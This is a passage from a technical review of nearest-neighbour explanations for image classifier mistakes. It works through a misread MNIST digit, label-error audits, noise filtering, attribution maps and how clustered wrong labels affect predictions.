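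Using the labels from all layers made little difference to accuracy. On MNIST the network got 99.2% of test digits right and the layered search 99.1%. The benefit of the layered search is its credibility figure, which can reveal that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Three neighbours with matching labels would not show this, because a nearest-neighbour search always returns something. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit network images of the letters A to J, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's softmax gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%.

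High credibility can also help show that an apparent mistake lies in the query's label, or that the image has no clear answer. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where the search strongly supported a class other than the recorded one. Among the MNIST images they found were a "4" labeled "9" and another that was probably a "5" the writer had corrected into a "0".

They also used neighbours to study a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used network classified as "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the photograph as a sign of bias related to skin colour. Its ten nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer showed basketball players, seven of them black and three white, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. These pictures fit an explanation based on skin colour, but also one based on the ball or the raised arm.

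Papernot and McDaniel had taken the neighbours only from the class that the network predicted, so all of them were certain to be labelled "basketball". The images did prompt a guess about the cause, which they tested by cropping the ball out of the photograph. The network's answer changed to "racket", which suggests that the ball had mattered.

### How far the neighbours change

An image's nearest neighbours can change with the layer used for the search. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and searched for neighbours in each of its 20 convolutional layers. For a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with the same colours but little common structure. The middle layers returned cars with a similar front, headlights and visible wheels. The deepest layers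 returned vehicles in general, some of which looked quite unlike the query image. At layer 15, the neighbours came from several classes and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply.

On MNIST, a vote among the neighbours from any layer but the first was at least slightly more accurate than the network itself, and the middle layers did best. High accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which layer to use for an explanation. Kenny and Keane's 128 features are a reasonable choice because everything the network does afterwards depends on them, but an earlier layer might have returned different digits with equally good labels.

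Dong and colleagues found that the number of neighbours, k, had only a minor effect on accuracy compared with the choice of layer. This is partly because a larger k keeps the closest images and only adds more distant ones. The number can still matter to a reader. If the three nearest images are all zeros, the case looks settled, but if the next seven were all sixes, the query would lie on the border between the two classes. The published figure for the misread "6" shows only three neighbours, so a reader cannot tell what the fourth was.

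Researchers measure such changes as neighbourhood overlap. They find each image's k nearest neighbours under two representations, calculate the share that appears in both lists, and average this over all the images. If an image's neighbours are P, Q and R in one layer and Q, R and S in another, its overlap is two thirds. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the measure to compare layers of one network, and *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses it to compare different networks. The latter cites a finding by Gröger and colleagues that close neighbours partly match across networks of different designs, even ones trained on different kinds of data. This makes it less likely that the neighbours are an accident of one network. But even when the average overlap is well above chance, a particular image may have no neighbours in common between the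 two representations.

Retraining the same network is the closest comparison, because only the random elements of training change. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes ten such runs on CIFAR-10. Cars lay next to trucks, and cats next to dogs, in all ten runs, but aeroplanes lay next to birds in only five. Frogs came between aeroplanes and birds in four others, and the last run had a different arrangement. These networks had to fit all ten classes into two dimensions, so a layer with 128 features, which has more room, might be more stable. The comparison also covers only whole classes, and no published test seems to show whether a misread digit keeps the same individual neighbours from one run to the next.

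If they did change, the original neighbours would still correctly describe the network that made the mistake. But if three zeros were close to the query in one run and far away in the next, their positions would depend on chance as well as the training data.

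## Wrong labels, ambiguous examples and overlapping features

According to premise 2, the three neighbours have misleading labels, because they are labelled "0" but look like sixes. Such labels may be wrong, or they may be correct labels for zeros that look like sixes. A network can also misclassify a digit when no nearby label is misleading. The right repair depends on which of these happened.

### Four conditions behind a mistake

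Suppose a network outputs "0" for a query recorded as "6", and the nearest training images all have the label "0". At least four conditions could lie behind this:

- A neighbour's label is wrong. Its writer meant a six, and the data set records a zero.
- A neighbour is an ambiguous example. Its writer meant a zero, so the label is right, but the closing stroke curls into the loop and the digit could pass for a six.
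- The features overlap. The neighbours are plain, round zeros and the query is a plain six, but the network places them close together, perhaps because its features respond strongly to the loop and hardly at all to the stem.
- The query's own label is wrong. Its writer meant a zero and the test set records a six, so the network was right.

These conditions can occur together. For example, one of the three neighbours might have a wrong label while the other two are ambiguous. The table lists the signs of each condition for the misread "6".

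| Condition | What the neighbours look like | What separates it from the others | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's label is wrong | Sixes | People who can't see the label call the neighbour "6", and its writer's other zeros look different | Correct the label and retrain |
| A neighbour is ambiguous | Something between a zero and a six | People disagree about the neighbour, or call it "6" although its writer's other zeros look the same | Keep the label, and collect more sixes written like the query |
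| The features overlap | Plain zeros | People call the neighbours "0" and the query "6", and the neighbours by activations are zeros too | Leave the labels alone, and change the network or add more varied sixes |
| The query's label is wrong | Zeros much like the query | People call the query "0" | Correct the test label, and leave the network alone |

The main check is blind relabelling, in which several people name each digit without seeing its recorded label. The digits should include the query and many ordinary examples. Otherwise, the labellers will soon realise that every image is a doubtful case.

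Blind relabelling cannot show whether features overlap, because that depends on the network. If people find all the digits easy to label, the next step is to search again by activations, since a search by contributions can return clear zeros even when the query lies among sixes in the feature layer. If the activation search returns sixes, the features do not overlap in that layer, and the mistake arises in the later scoring. If it also returns zeros, the features do overlap, and searching earlier layers can show where the nearest examples change from sixes to zeros.

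### Why the picture cannot separate the first two

A reader of Kenny and Keane's figure sees each neighbour's image and knows its recorded label, but may not be able to tell whether that label is correct. Suppose one person writes a six with a short, curled stem, and somebody records it as "0" by mistake. Another person writes a zero but lets the pen run on into the loop. The two images could match pixel for pixel, and both would have the label "0", although only the second label is right. The images don't contain information about which digit each writer meant, and a sharper scan or a better distance measure would not add it.

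Blind relabelling narrows the possibilities but doesn't always show whether a label is wrong. If five people all read a neighbour labelled "0" as a "6", it could be a mislabelled six or a zero so badly formed that nobody recognises it. The writer's other digits are better evidence. If that person's zeros regularly have the same curl, the label is probably right. This comparison should be possible for MNIST, because Yadav and Bottou traced its images back to the original scans.

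Readers' own handwriting habits can also mislead them. *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* suggests that differences between American and European handwriting may cause problems in MNIST. Many Europeans write a "1" with a long upstroke, which an American may take for a "7". Five American readers could therefore agree to change a label that was already correct.

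The writer's intention matters for the training labels even if everyone reads the digit as a six. For a single digit with no context, "6" is still the best guess, and a network that outputs it is doing as well as anyone could. But if 30 of every 100 digits with a certain shape were meant as zeros, a network trained on the true labels can learn to give "0" a probability of about 30% for that shape. If somebody relabels all 30 as sixes, the network will learn to be certain that the shape is a six, and it will be wrong about three times in ten.

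### How common wrong labels are

When the evidence fits two conditions equally well, it helps to know which is more common. The usual starting point is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which audits the test data of ten widely used data sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers first used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious ones.

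The method trains a model by cross-validation, so that the probabilities for each image come from a model that has not trained on that image. It then estimates how many labels in the set are wrong, and flags that number of images, starting with those that have the lowest margin:

$$m(x) = \hat{p}(y \mid x) - \max_{j \ne y} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Here y is the recorded label and the hats mark the model's estimated probabilities. If the model gives a digit labelled "0" a probability of 0.05 for "0" and 0.90 for "6", the margin is −0.85, and the digit will come near the top of the list.

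Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image. Each worker chose the recorded label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone. The table shows four of the image sets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives the number of images where a majority preferred the model's label. These cases come closest to wrong labels in the strict sense.

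| Data set | Images | Flagged | Errors | Error rate | Majority preferred the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 (0.10%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 (0.18%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 (3.18%) |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 (2.86%) |

MNIST is by far the cleanest of the four. For three of its other five errors, most workers accepted neither label, and for the remaining two, no answer had a majority. At the other extreme, Northcutt and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million quick sketches.

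The figures are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged images. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed a random sample of images that the method had not flagged, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. The experts found label errors in 16% of this sample, which raises the estimated error rate for the whole set from about 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the errors were in photographs that showed two of the classes. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that the experts would have replaced with the model's choice.

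Other audits of ImageNet confirm that the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators looked at 10,000 images, and for 150 of them, or 1.5%, nobody selected the recorded label. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), researchers worked with ecologists on a stricter review of 13,450 images in 269 classes, mostly wild animals. They put the error rate at 12% overall and above 90% in some classes. Few people can tell similar species apart, so non-experts would probably have missed many of these errors. Digit labels are easier to check, since experts have little advantage over anyone else.

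### What the rates imply for the misread "6"

The neighbours come from the training set, which Northcutt and colleagues' audit of MNIST did not cover. *Confident Learning* (2019), the earlier paper that set out their method, shows the 24 most suspicious training digits and marks several as overt errors, but gives no overall rate. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (Müller and Markert, 2019) also reports mislabelled images in MNIST.

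If the training set has the same error rate as the test set, between 60 and 90 of its 60,000 labels are wrong. There are 90 ways to record one digit as another, so if the errors were spread evenly, the whole training set would contain about one six recorded as a zero. Errors are more common between digits that look alike, so there may be several, and the workers will have missed some. Even so, it would be surprising if all three neighbours of one query had wrong labels.

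Ambiguous digits seem to be more common. Of the 100 test digits that the model flagged, the workers accepted the recorded label for 85. Some of these must have been easy for people to read and hard only for the model, but others were poorly written, including one that Northcutt and colleagues describe as probably a badly drawn "5". This supports the view that the three neighbours are cursive zeros with correct labels.

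The query's own label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Ten wrong labels are a tiny share of 10,000 test digits, but they can be a much larger share of the apparent mistakes, because a correct output for a mislabelled digit always counts as a mistake. The network that Yadav and Bottou trained gave an output that differed from the label for about 82 test digits. If it read all ten clearly mislabelled digits as people do, those ten would make up about 12% of its apparent mistakes. The share would be higher for a better network, which makes fewer real mistakes.

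Northcutt and colleagues found that even when all five workers agreed on a correction, the new label was occasionally wrong. These mistakes matter little for an overall rate, but they are a reason to be careful when judging three particular images.

### Removing examples that disagree with their neighbours

Nearest neighbours can also help to find wrong labels. The idea goes back to Wilson, who in 1972 proposed discarding any training example whose label does not fit those of its three nearest neighbours. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, apply it to neural networks:

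1. Train a preliminary network on the data, including the wrong labels.
2. For each training example, find the k nearest examples in the logit layer, which holds the class scores before the softmax.
3. Remove the example if its label differs from the commonest label among those neighbours.
4. Train a new network on the remaining examples.

A person can also review the suspicious examples instead of having the program remove them. Bahri and colleagues set k to 500 for images, which is far more neighbors than anyone would show in an explanation.

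The paper tests its filter by giving some training examples wrong labels and measuring how well the final network classifies clean test data. A small set of examples kept trusted labels, and the share of the other labels that were corrupted ranged from none to all. On MNIST, with 5% of the labels trusted and the wrong ones chosen at random, the area under the curve of test error against noise rate was 2.75 without filtering and 0.40 with it (lower is better). Training on the trusted examples alone gave 0.69, so the filter left a good deal of useful data in place. The paper reports the final network's test error but not the share of wrong labels that the filter caught.

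The method did less well when the errors had a pattern. In the "hard flip" condition, a corrupted example had a 50% chance of receiving one particular other class, to imitate confusion between similar classes. Filtering then did worse than some competing methods on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers. Bahri and colleagues explain that a majority vote cannot easily filter out such structured errors, since many neighbours may have the same wrong label.

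Their theory gives a more exact account of when wrong labels support each other. It covers the case of two classes, and its guarantee that the vote will work requires, among other things, that

$$k \le K \cdot S^{D} \cdot n$$

where n is the number of uncorrupted examples, S is the smallest distance between any two examples with wrong labels, D is the number of dimensions and K is a constant. There is also a minimum for k, so if S is too small, no value of k satisfies both limits. In ten dimensions, halving S divides the largest permitted k by 1,024. The guarantee is a cautious one, and the vote can succeed outside it. But a simulation in two dimensions showed the same tendency. Bahri and colleagues arranged 100 wrongly labelled points in a grid among 100 clean ones, and accuracy fell as they moved the grid points closer together.

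If the labels in premise 2 were wrong, the misread "6" would have such a cluster nearby: three sixes labelled "0", probably close to each other as well as to the query. Under Wilson's rule with k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of each mislabelled six could include the other two, so the vote would confirm the wrong label. With k = 500, hundreds of correctly labelled sixes could outvote them. A good way to check a suspicious neighbour is therefore to look at many more of its own neighbours than the three images in the figure.

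This works only if the network still places the mislabelled sixes among other sixes. A network that has learned their wrong labels may have moved them among the zeros, where even a vote of 500 neighbours would give "0". Müller and Markert warn of a similar problem in their own method, which relies on a classifier's probabilities. A classifier that memorises every example also gives the wrong labels high probabilities, so they discourage memorisation by stopping training early and switching off random parts of the network during training. For the "6", it would be safer to calculate the features with a network that had never trained on the three neighbours.

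Bahri and colleagues' theory also shows why voting cannot separate wrong labels from ambiguous examples. Under the theory's conditions, the vote matches a label if and only if that label is the likelier of the two classes for that kind of input. The likelier class may not be the true class of a particular input. Suppose 100 digits share a certain shape, and 70 are sixes and 30 are zeros, all correctly labeled. The vote will be "6" for every one of them, so the filter will remove all 30 zeros. The guarantee does not cover inputs for which the two classes are about equally likely, and many ambiguous digits fall into this group.

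*KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the neighbours to replace suspicious labels, so the examples remain available for training. It reports that voting among the whole training set works poorly when many labels are wrong, so only the examples with the lowest loss over the course of training vote. Relabelling mislabelled sixes makes better use of them than removing them. It is worse for cursive zeros, because a filter would only leave them out, while this method could keep them in the training set with the label "6".

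### Using mistakes to find wrong labels

A different approach starts from the queries. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) noticed that a query's nearest training example was sometimes mislabelled, and that this tended to happen when its label differed from the network's output for the query. Their detector, based on this observation, flags the nearest example whenever its label and the network's output differ.

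The test used BERT, a widely used language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 1,666 training examples, 10%, or about 167, were deliberately mislabelled. Averaged over three runs, 84% of the examples the detector flagged were really mislabelled (its precision), and it flagged 73% of all the mislabelled examples (its recall). That amounts to roughly 145 flagged examples, of which about 122 had wrong labels. The comparison method ranked the training examples by their loss, highest first. Someone using that list would have had to check about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 examples, to find as many wrong labels.

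This is a strong result, but the detector would not help with the misread "6". It flags a neighbour only when the neighbour's label differs from the network's output. Here all three labels match the output, so the detector would flag none of the neighbours even if all three were mislabelled sixes. It would hardly ever flag anything on MNIST if combined with Kenny and Keane's search, which agrees with the network almost perfectly.

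The rule works best when the network has not learned the wrong label. Suppose a clear six in the training set is labelled "0", the network has still learned to classify such digits as "6", and a similar six arrives as a query. The network outputs "6" but the nearest neighbour's label is "0", so the detector flags the mismatch, even though the network classified the query correctly. The wrong labels that Rajani and colleagues' rule can find are therefore largely ones that did not mislead the network about the query, whereas premise 2 concerns labels that did.

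### Errors between similar classes

The table shows Rajani and colleagues' figures alongside those for two detectors that use a classifier's probabilities instead of neighbours. Müller and Markert's method ranks training examples by the probability a trained network gives their recorded label, lowest first. Their figures in the table assume that a person reviews as many examples as there are wrong labels, so precision and recall are equal.

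| Detector | Data | Wrong labels added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajani and colleagues | Sentence pairs | 10% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| *Confident Learning* | CIFAR-10 | 20% or 40% | 0.64–0.82 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Müller and Markert | Fashion-MNIST | 3%, any class | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Müller and Markert | CIFAR-100 | 3%, any class | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Müller and Markert | CIFAR-100 | 3%, similar classes only | 0.31 | 0.31 |

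The first three rows use different data and different amounts of noise, so they do not show which method is better. The last two rows can be compared directly. When Müller and Markert swapped labels only within groups of similar classes, recall fell from 0.67 to 0.31. A rose labelled as a tulip is harder to find than a flower labelled as a lorry.

Müller and Markert cite earlier surveys that divide label noise into three kinds. In the simplest, any example can receive any wrong label. In the second, the error depends on the true class, so a lion may become a leopard but not a tree. In the hardest, the error also depends on the individual image, so only the big yellowish cats become lions. Most wrong labels in handwriting are probably of this last kind, because a clerk is far more likely to record a six as a zero if it looks like one. Detectors tested on random errors may therefore do considerably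 worse on the errors that matter for premise 2.

All these figures are from 2019 and 2020, and newer detectors may well do better. But no detector that uses only images and labels can separate mislabelled digits from ambiguous ones with certainty, because it has no reliable record of which digit the writer meant. It can still flag suspicious digits for people to check.

### Feeding the neighbours back into the network

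*Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors* (Bilgin and Gunestas, 2021) proposes a way to infer a mistake's cause from its nearest training examples. The method runs each of these examples through the network and compares the output with the example's label. This gives five cases, which the table shows for a "6" read as a "0".

| Neighbour's label | Network's output for the neighbour | Interpretation |
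|---|---|---|
| "6" | "6" | The network fits such examples well, and the mistake is unexpected |
| "6" | Any other digit | The network may fit the data poorly, which could be the cause |
| Another digit, such as "0" | The same as the label | The neighbour may have disrupted the prediction; if most neighbours are like this, the query is probably an outlier or near a class boundary |
| Another digit | Wrong, and not "0" | No clue |
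| Another digit | Wrong, and "0" | The network treats the query like its neighbours, and the query may be an outlier in its own class |

In their first test, Bilgin and Gunestas used the Iris data, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. A small network misclassified two of the 50 test flowers, including a versicolor that it labelled a virginica. Of this flower's 11 nearest neighbours, the network classified ten correctly, eight virginicas and two versicolors. The other was a virginica that it labelled a versicolor. Bilgin and Gunestas concluded that the misclassified versicolor was an outlier or lay near a boundary, and a plot of the petal measurements showed it close to the border between the two species.

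They then applied the method to CIFAR-10, using a network that was right only 68.6% of the time and made 3,139 mistakes. They searched by activations and took three neighbours for each mistake. Almost half of these neighbours belonged to a different class from the query and were classified correctly. In one example, the network mistook a frog for a deer, and nine of the frog's 11 nearest neighbours fell into this group.

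The method improves on a plain row of neighbours because it shows the network's output for each one as well as its label. But it treats every recorded label as the true class, and none of its five cases allows for a wrong one. Suppose the three neighbours of the "6" are labelled "0" and the network outputs "0" for them. The method would count them as correctly classified zeros whether they were mislabelled sixes, cursive zeros or plain, round zeros. The interpretation would be the same each time, that the query is an outlier or near a boundary, even though the remedies are quite different. If the query itself had the wrong label, the method would try to explain a mistake that never happened.

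The Iris result is also limited evidence for the method. Any reasonably good classifier would be expected to make mistakes near a class boundary, so the plot would probably have looked much the same whatever method had picked out the flower. A better test would use mistakes whose cause is already known. Bilgin and Gunestas (2022) move in this direction in *Exploring Root Causes of CNN-Based Image Classifier Failures Using 3-Nearest Neighbors*. They deliberately built networks that underfit, overfit or fit MNIST and CIFAR-10 about right, then examined the three nearest neighbours of each mistake. They name underfitting, overfitting and outliers as possible causes. Adding deliberately mislabelled training digits would show whether the method can recognise wrong labels at all.

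### Heat maps and wrong labels

Many explanations of image classifiers do not use training examples. A feature-attribution map, for example, marks the parts of an image that count most towards the output, usually as a heat map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether these maps can reveal wrong labels in the training set.

Researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after reversing the labels of 10% of the training images, which lowered its accuracy on test images from 94% to 88%. They then compared attribution maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. Across all the attribution methods they tried, the maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, so someone looking at a map would have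 had little chance of noticing that the label had been wrong.

The same methods did much better at exposing misleading backgrounds. When Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, the attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds that the network had learned to rely on. The maps helped here because they can show where in an image the evidence lies. A wrong label changes which class the evidence counts for, but the relevant part of the image may stay the same, as when a bird's head is the evidence whether the bird is labeled "bird" or "dog".

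There are also technical reasons for the maps to be so similar. Some of the methods show only how strongly each pixel affects the score, not whether it raises or lowers it. With two classes and a single output, a pixel that counted towards "bird" in one network and "dog" in the other could therefore look the same in both maps. A network can also ignore a wrong label on a training image and still output the true class, in which case its map would probably change little. The result therefore applies best to maps of mislabelled training images in a two-class problem, and less well to a test digit that the network has misread.

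For premise 2, neighbours have an advantage over heat maps because they show the recorded labels next to the images. A person can see an image labelled "0" that looks like a six and suspect that something is wrong. A heat map of the query would show at most that the network had responded to the loop.

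## How a misleading label changes the answer for similar inputs

Premise 3 of the argument about the misread "6" is that the network would have answered differently if the neighbours had had other labels. This requires that the label on one training image can affect the output for a similar image. In the nearest-neighbour rule, the label counts as a vote. In a neural network, each training step on an image also changes the scores of similar images, and for the last layer this change has an exact formula.

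### How a vote cancels scattered errors

Suppose there are two classes, "0" and "6", and all the query's nearest neighbours are really sixes. Each neighbour's label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With k = 1 the rule copies a single label, so it errs 10% of the time. With k = 3 it errs only if at least two of the three labels are wrong. The chance of exactly two wrong labels is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 and the chance of three is 0.1³ = 0.001, which makes 0.028 in total. For any odd k and a chance ε of a wrong label, the formula is

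$$P(\text{error})=\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{k-j}$$

With k = 5 this gives about 0.0086, less than a tenth of the error rate for k = 1.

More classes help further, because the wrong votes are spread over more labels. With ten digits, if each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine, the correct label can win with two votes out of five, provided the other three all differ. The error rate for k = 5 then falls to about 0.003, counting ties as errors. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for any number of classes, and its predictions closely matched the accuracy of nearest-neighbour voting on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

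### Why clustered errors survive the vote

All this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one six in ten is cursive, and that a clerk records 82% of the cursive sixes as zeros but only 2% of the plain ones. Overall, 10% of the labels are wrong, as before. If cursive queries have only cursive neighbours and plain queries only plain ones, the rule errs at these rates:

| k | Scattered errors | Clustered errors, plain query | Clustered errors, cursive query | Clustered errors, all queries |
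|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.12% | 91% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% | 96% | 9.6% |

Using more neighbours makes the answer worse for a cursive six, because most of them have the wrong label. Extra votes help when the rate of wrong labels is below 50%, though slowly if it is close to half. Even at a low error rate, extra votes can fail to help if the errors share a cause. If the three neighbours come from one batch that a clerk labelled either all correctly or all wrongly, their three votes give no more information than one, and the rule errs as often with k = 3 as with k = 1.

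If 82 of every 100 cursive digits near a cursive six were genuine zeros, the six would get the same results as in the table, even with no labelling errors.

Real labelling errors probably cluster, since ambiguous digits are the most likely to be mislabelled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) imitates such errors by degrading images, including MNIST digits, until a different label becomes the most plausible. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares ten rounds of simulated errors that depend only on the class with ten rounds that depend on the individual example, using data where the examples are linked to one another. The class-dependent errors fell on different examples each time, while the example-dependent errors repeatedly fell on the same ones.

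That paper also suggests that clustered errors may do limited harm to overall performance, since models are already unsure about such examples. This could well be true on average over a whole test set. In the table above, clustering makes the plain queries safer, which are nine tenths of the total, but anyone explaining a particular mistake is concerned with the other tenth.

### What one training step does to the query

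A network can only be affected by a label through its weights. Let h_i be the activations of training image i in the layer just before the class scores, and let W be the weights, with one row per class. Leaving out the constants, the scores are z_i = W h_i, and a softmax turns them into probabilities p_i. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label y. Its slope with respect to the scores is

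$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}=p_i-e_y$$

where e_y is a list with 1 for class y and 0 for every other class. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the slope with respect to W is this list multiplied by h_i. A step of gradient descent moves the weights a short way against the slope:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\eta\,(e_y-p_i)\,h_i^{\top}$$

If the query has activations h, the step on image i changes the query's scores by

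$$\Delta z=W_{\text{new}}h-Wh=\eta\,(e_y-p_i)\,\langle h_i,h\rangle$$

This change is the training image's pull on the query. The first factor, η, is the learning rate, which scales every step. The second, e_y − p_i, is positive for the recorded class and negative for the others, so the step moves the query towards the recorded label even if that label is wrong. This factor is larger when the network fits the image badly at that step. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.99, the entry for that class is only 0.01, but at a probability of 0.10 it is 0.90. The third factor is the inner product, which multiplies the two images' activations feature by feature and adds up the results. It is large when both images strongly activate the same features.

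For example, suppose a network has two features, weights of (0, 2) for "0" and (2.1, 0) for "6", and a learning rate of 0.1. The query is a six with activations (2, 2). It scores 4.0 for "0" and 4.2 for "6", so the network classifies it correctly. The table shows how one step on each of four training images would change the query's score for "0". With two classes, the score for "6" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

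| Image | Label | Activations | Distance to query | Inner product | Probability of its label | Change in query's "0" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "0" | (1.9, 2.2) | 0.22 | 8.2 | 0.60 | +0.33 |
| B | "0" | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.10 | +0.54 |
| C | "0" | (0.0, 3.0) | 2.24 | 6.0 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| D | "6" | (2.2, 1.8) | 0.28 | 8.0 | 0.73 | −0.21 |

A training step on B raises the query's score for "0" to 4.54 and lowers its score for "6" to 3.66, so the network now misclassifies the query. B is more than four times as far from the query as A, the nearest neighbour, but it affects the query's scores more because the network fits B's label so badly. C has the same inner product with the query as B but hardly affects the scores, since the network already fits C's label. D, a correctly labelled six, moves the query's scores back toward "6".

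The inner product also differs from distance. An image with activations (4, 4) is further from the query than any in the table, yet its inner product with the query is 16, twice that of an exact copy of the query. The three nearest images in a finished network are therefore not necessarily the ones that contributed most to its answer. The search uses the activations at the end of training, while the pull depends on the activations and the fit at every training step.

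The formula is exact only for a single training step that updates just the last layer. A full training step also changes the earlier layers, which changes every image's activations. In Kenny and Keane's digit network, two more layers follow the feature layer, so the formula applies to activations closer to the output than the 128 activations that their search compares. Still, like the gradient similarity that Hanawa and colleagues tested, the formula combines the similarity between inputs with a comparison of errors.

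### How networks tolerate random labels

Over many training steps, the effects of similar images balance out. Suppose 100 training images have the same activations, and 80 are labeled "6" and 20 are labeled "0". When the network gives "6" a probability of 80%, each of the 80 images raises the score for "6" with a strength of 0.2, and each of the 20 lowers it with a strength of 0.8. Both totals are 16, so the effects cancel. The network still outputs "6", the majority label, for all 100 images.

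Drory and colleagues found roughly this pattern in trained convolutional networks. When they gave some training images random labels, the network's probabilities for a test image tended to match the mix of labels around it. With 30% random labels on CIFAR-10, that means about 73% for the true class and 3% for each of the other nine. They also directly compared the probabilities of a network trained on clean labels with the labels of each image's neighbours and found a close match. For this comparison, they chose the best number of neighbours between 10 and 300 separately for each image, which makes a close match easier to get.

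*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that classifiers can tolerate wrong labels. It added up to 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so at the highest noise level 11 of every 101 labels were correct. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. If its predicted probabilities matched the label frequencies, it would give the true class a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, and every other class 9.9%. That difference of one percentage point is enough for a correct answer, because the network outputs the class with the highest probability.

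The network needed many correct labels to learn such a small difference. With 10 random labels for each correct one, it took about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it took about 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within each batch, the group of examples whose gradients training averages at each step. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy.

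Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, for K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided that the rate of evenly spread wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point at which the true label is no longer the most common.

These results don't cover errors that cluster on one kind of image. Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favoured particular wrong classes, and accuracy held up until the favoured wrong label was almost as common as the right one. But the label errors depended only on the digit's class, so a cursive six was no more likely to be mislabelled than a plain one.

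Drory and colleagues divided each class into groups of similar images, using the activations of a network trained on clean labels, and gave every image in one group the same wrong label. Accuracy fell to about 80% when 20% of MNIST's labels were wrong in this way, but stayed close to 100% when the same share of wrong labels was scattered at random. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a similar loss, up to about 20% of test accuracy, from 20% noise that favours particular classes.

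This is good evidence that a cluster of wrong labels can change the answer for similar inputs, since only the arrangement of the wrong labels differed. But the clusters were very large: a fifth of an MNIST class is about 1,200 images, while the explanation of the misread "6" relies on three. Three labels could hardly form a majority among that many images, so they would have to affect the network in some other way.

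### Fitting the wrong labels exactly

Networks can also learn individual wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks as usual. A small version of the Inception network fitted all the random labels, but its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, no better than guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle. Under classical theory, a model flexible enough to fit random labels should do badly on new images even when trained on correct labels, but these networks do well.

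A network can fit wrong labels on its training images and still classify test images accurately. The studies of tolerance and of fitting also used different set-ups. In their main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues used each image many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, and no network can fit several labels for the same image. They got almost the same results when the randomly labelled images were all different, but that check used 2,500 correctly labelled images, which left at most 23 randomly labelled MNIST images for each. Drory and colleagues stopped training early to keep their networks from memorising wrong labels.

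In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) show both kinds of behaviour in the same training runs. They replaced a share of MNIST's labels with random incorrect ones and trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 passes (epochs) through the training set. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels fitted at the end |
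|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
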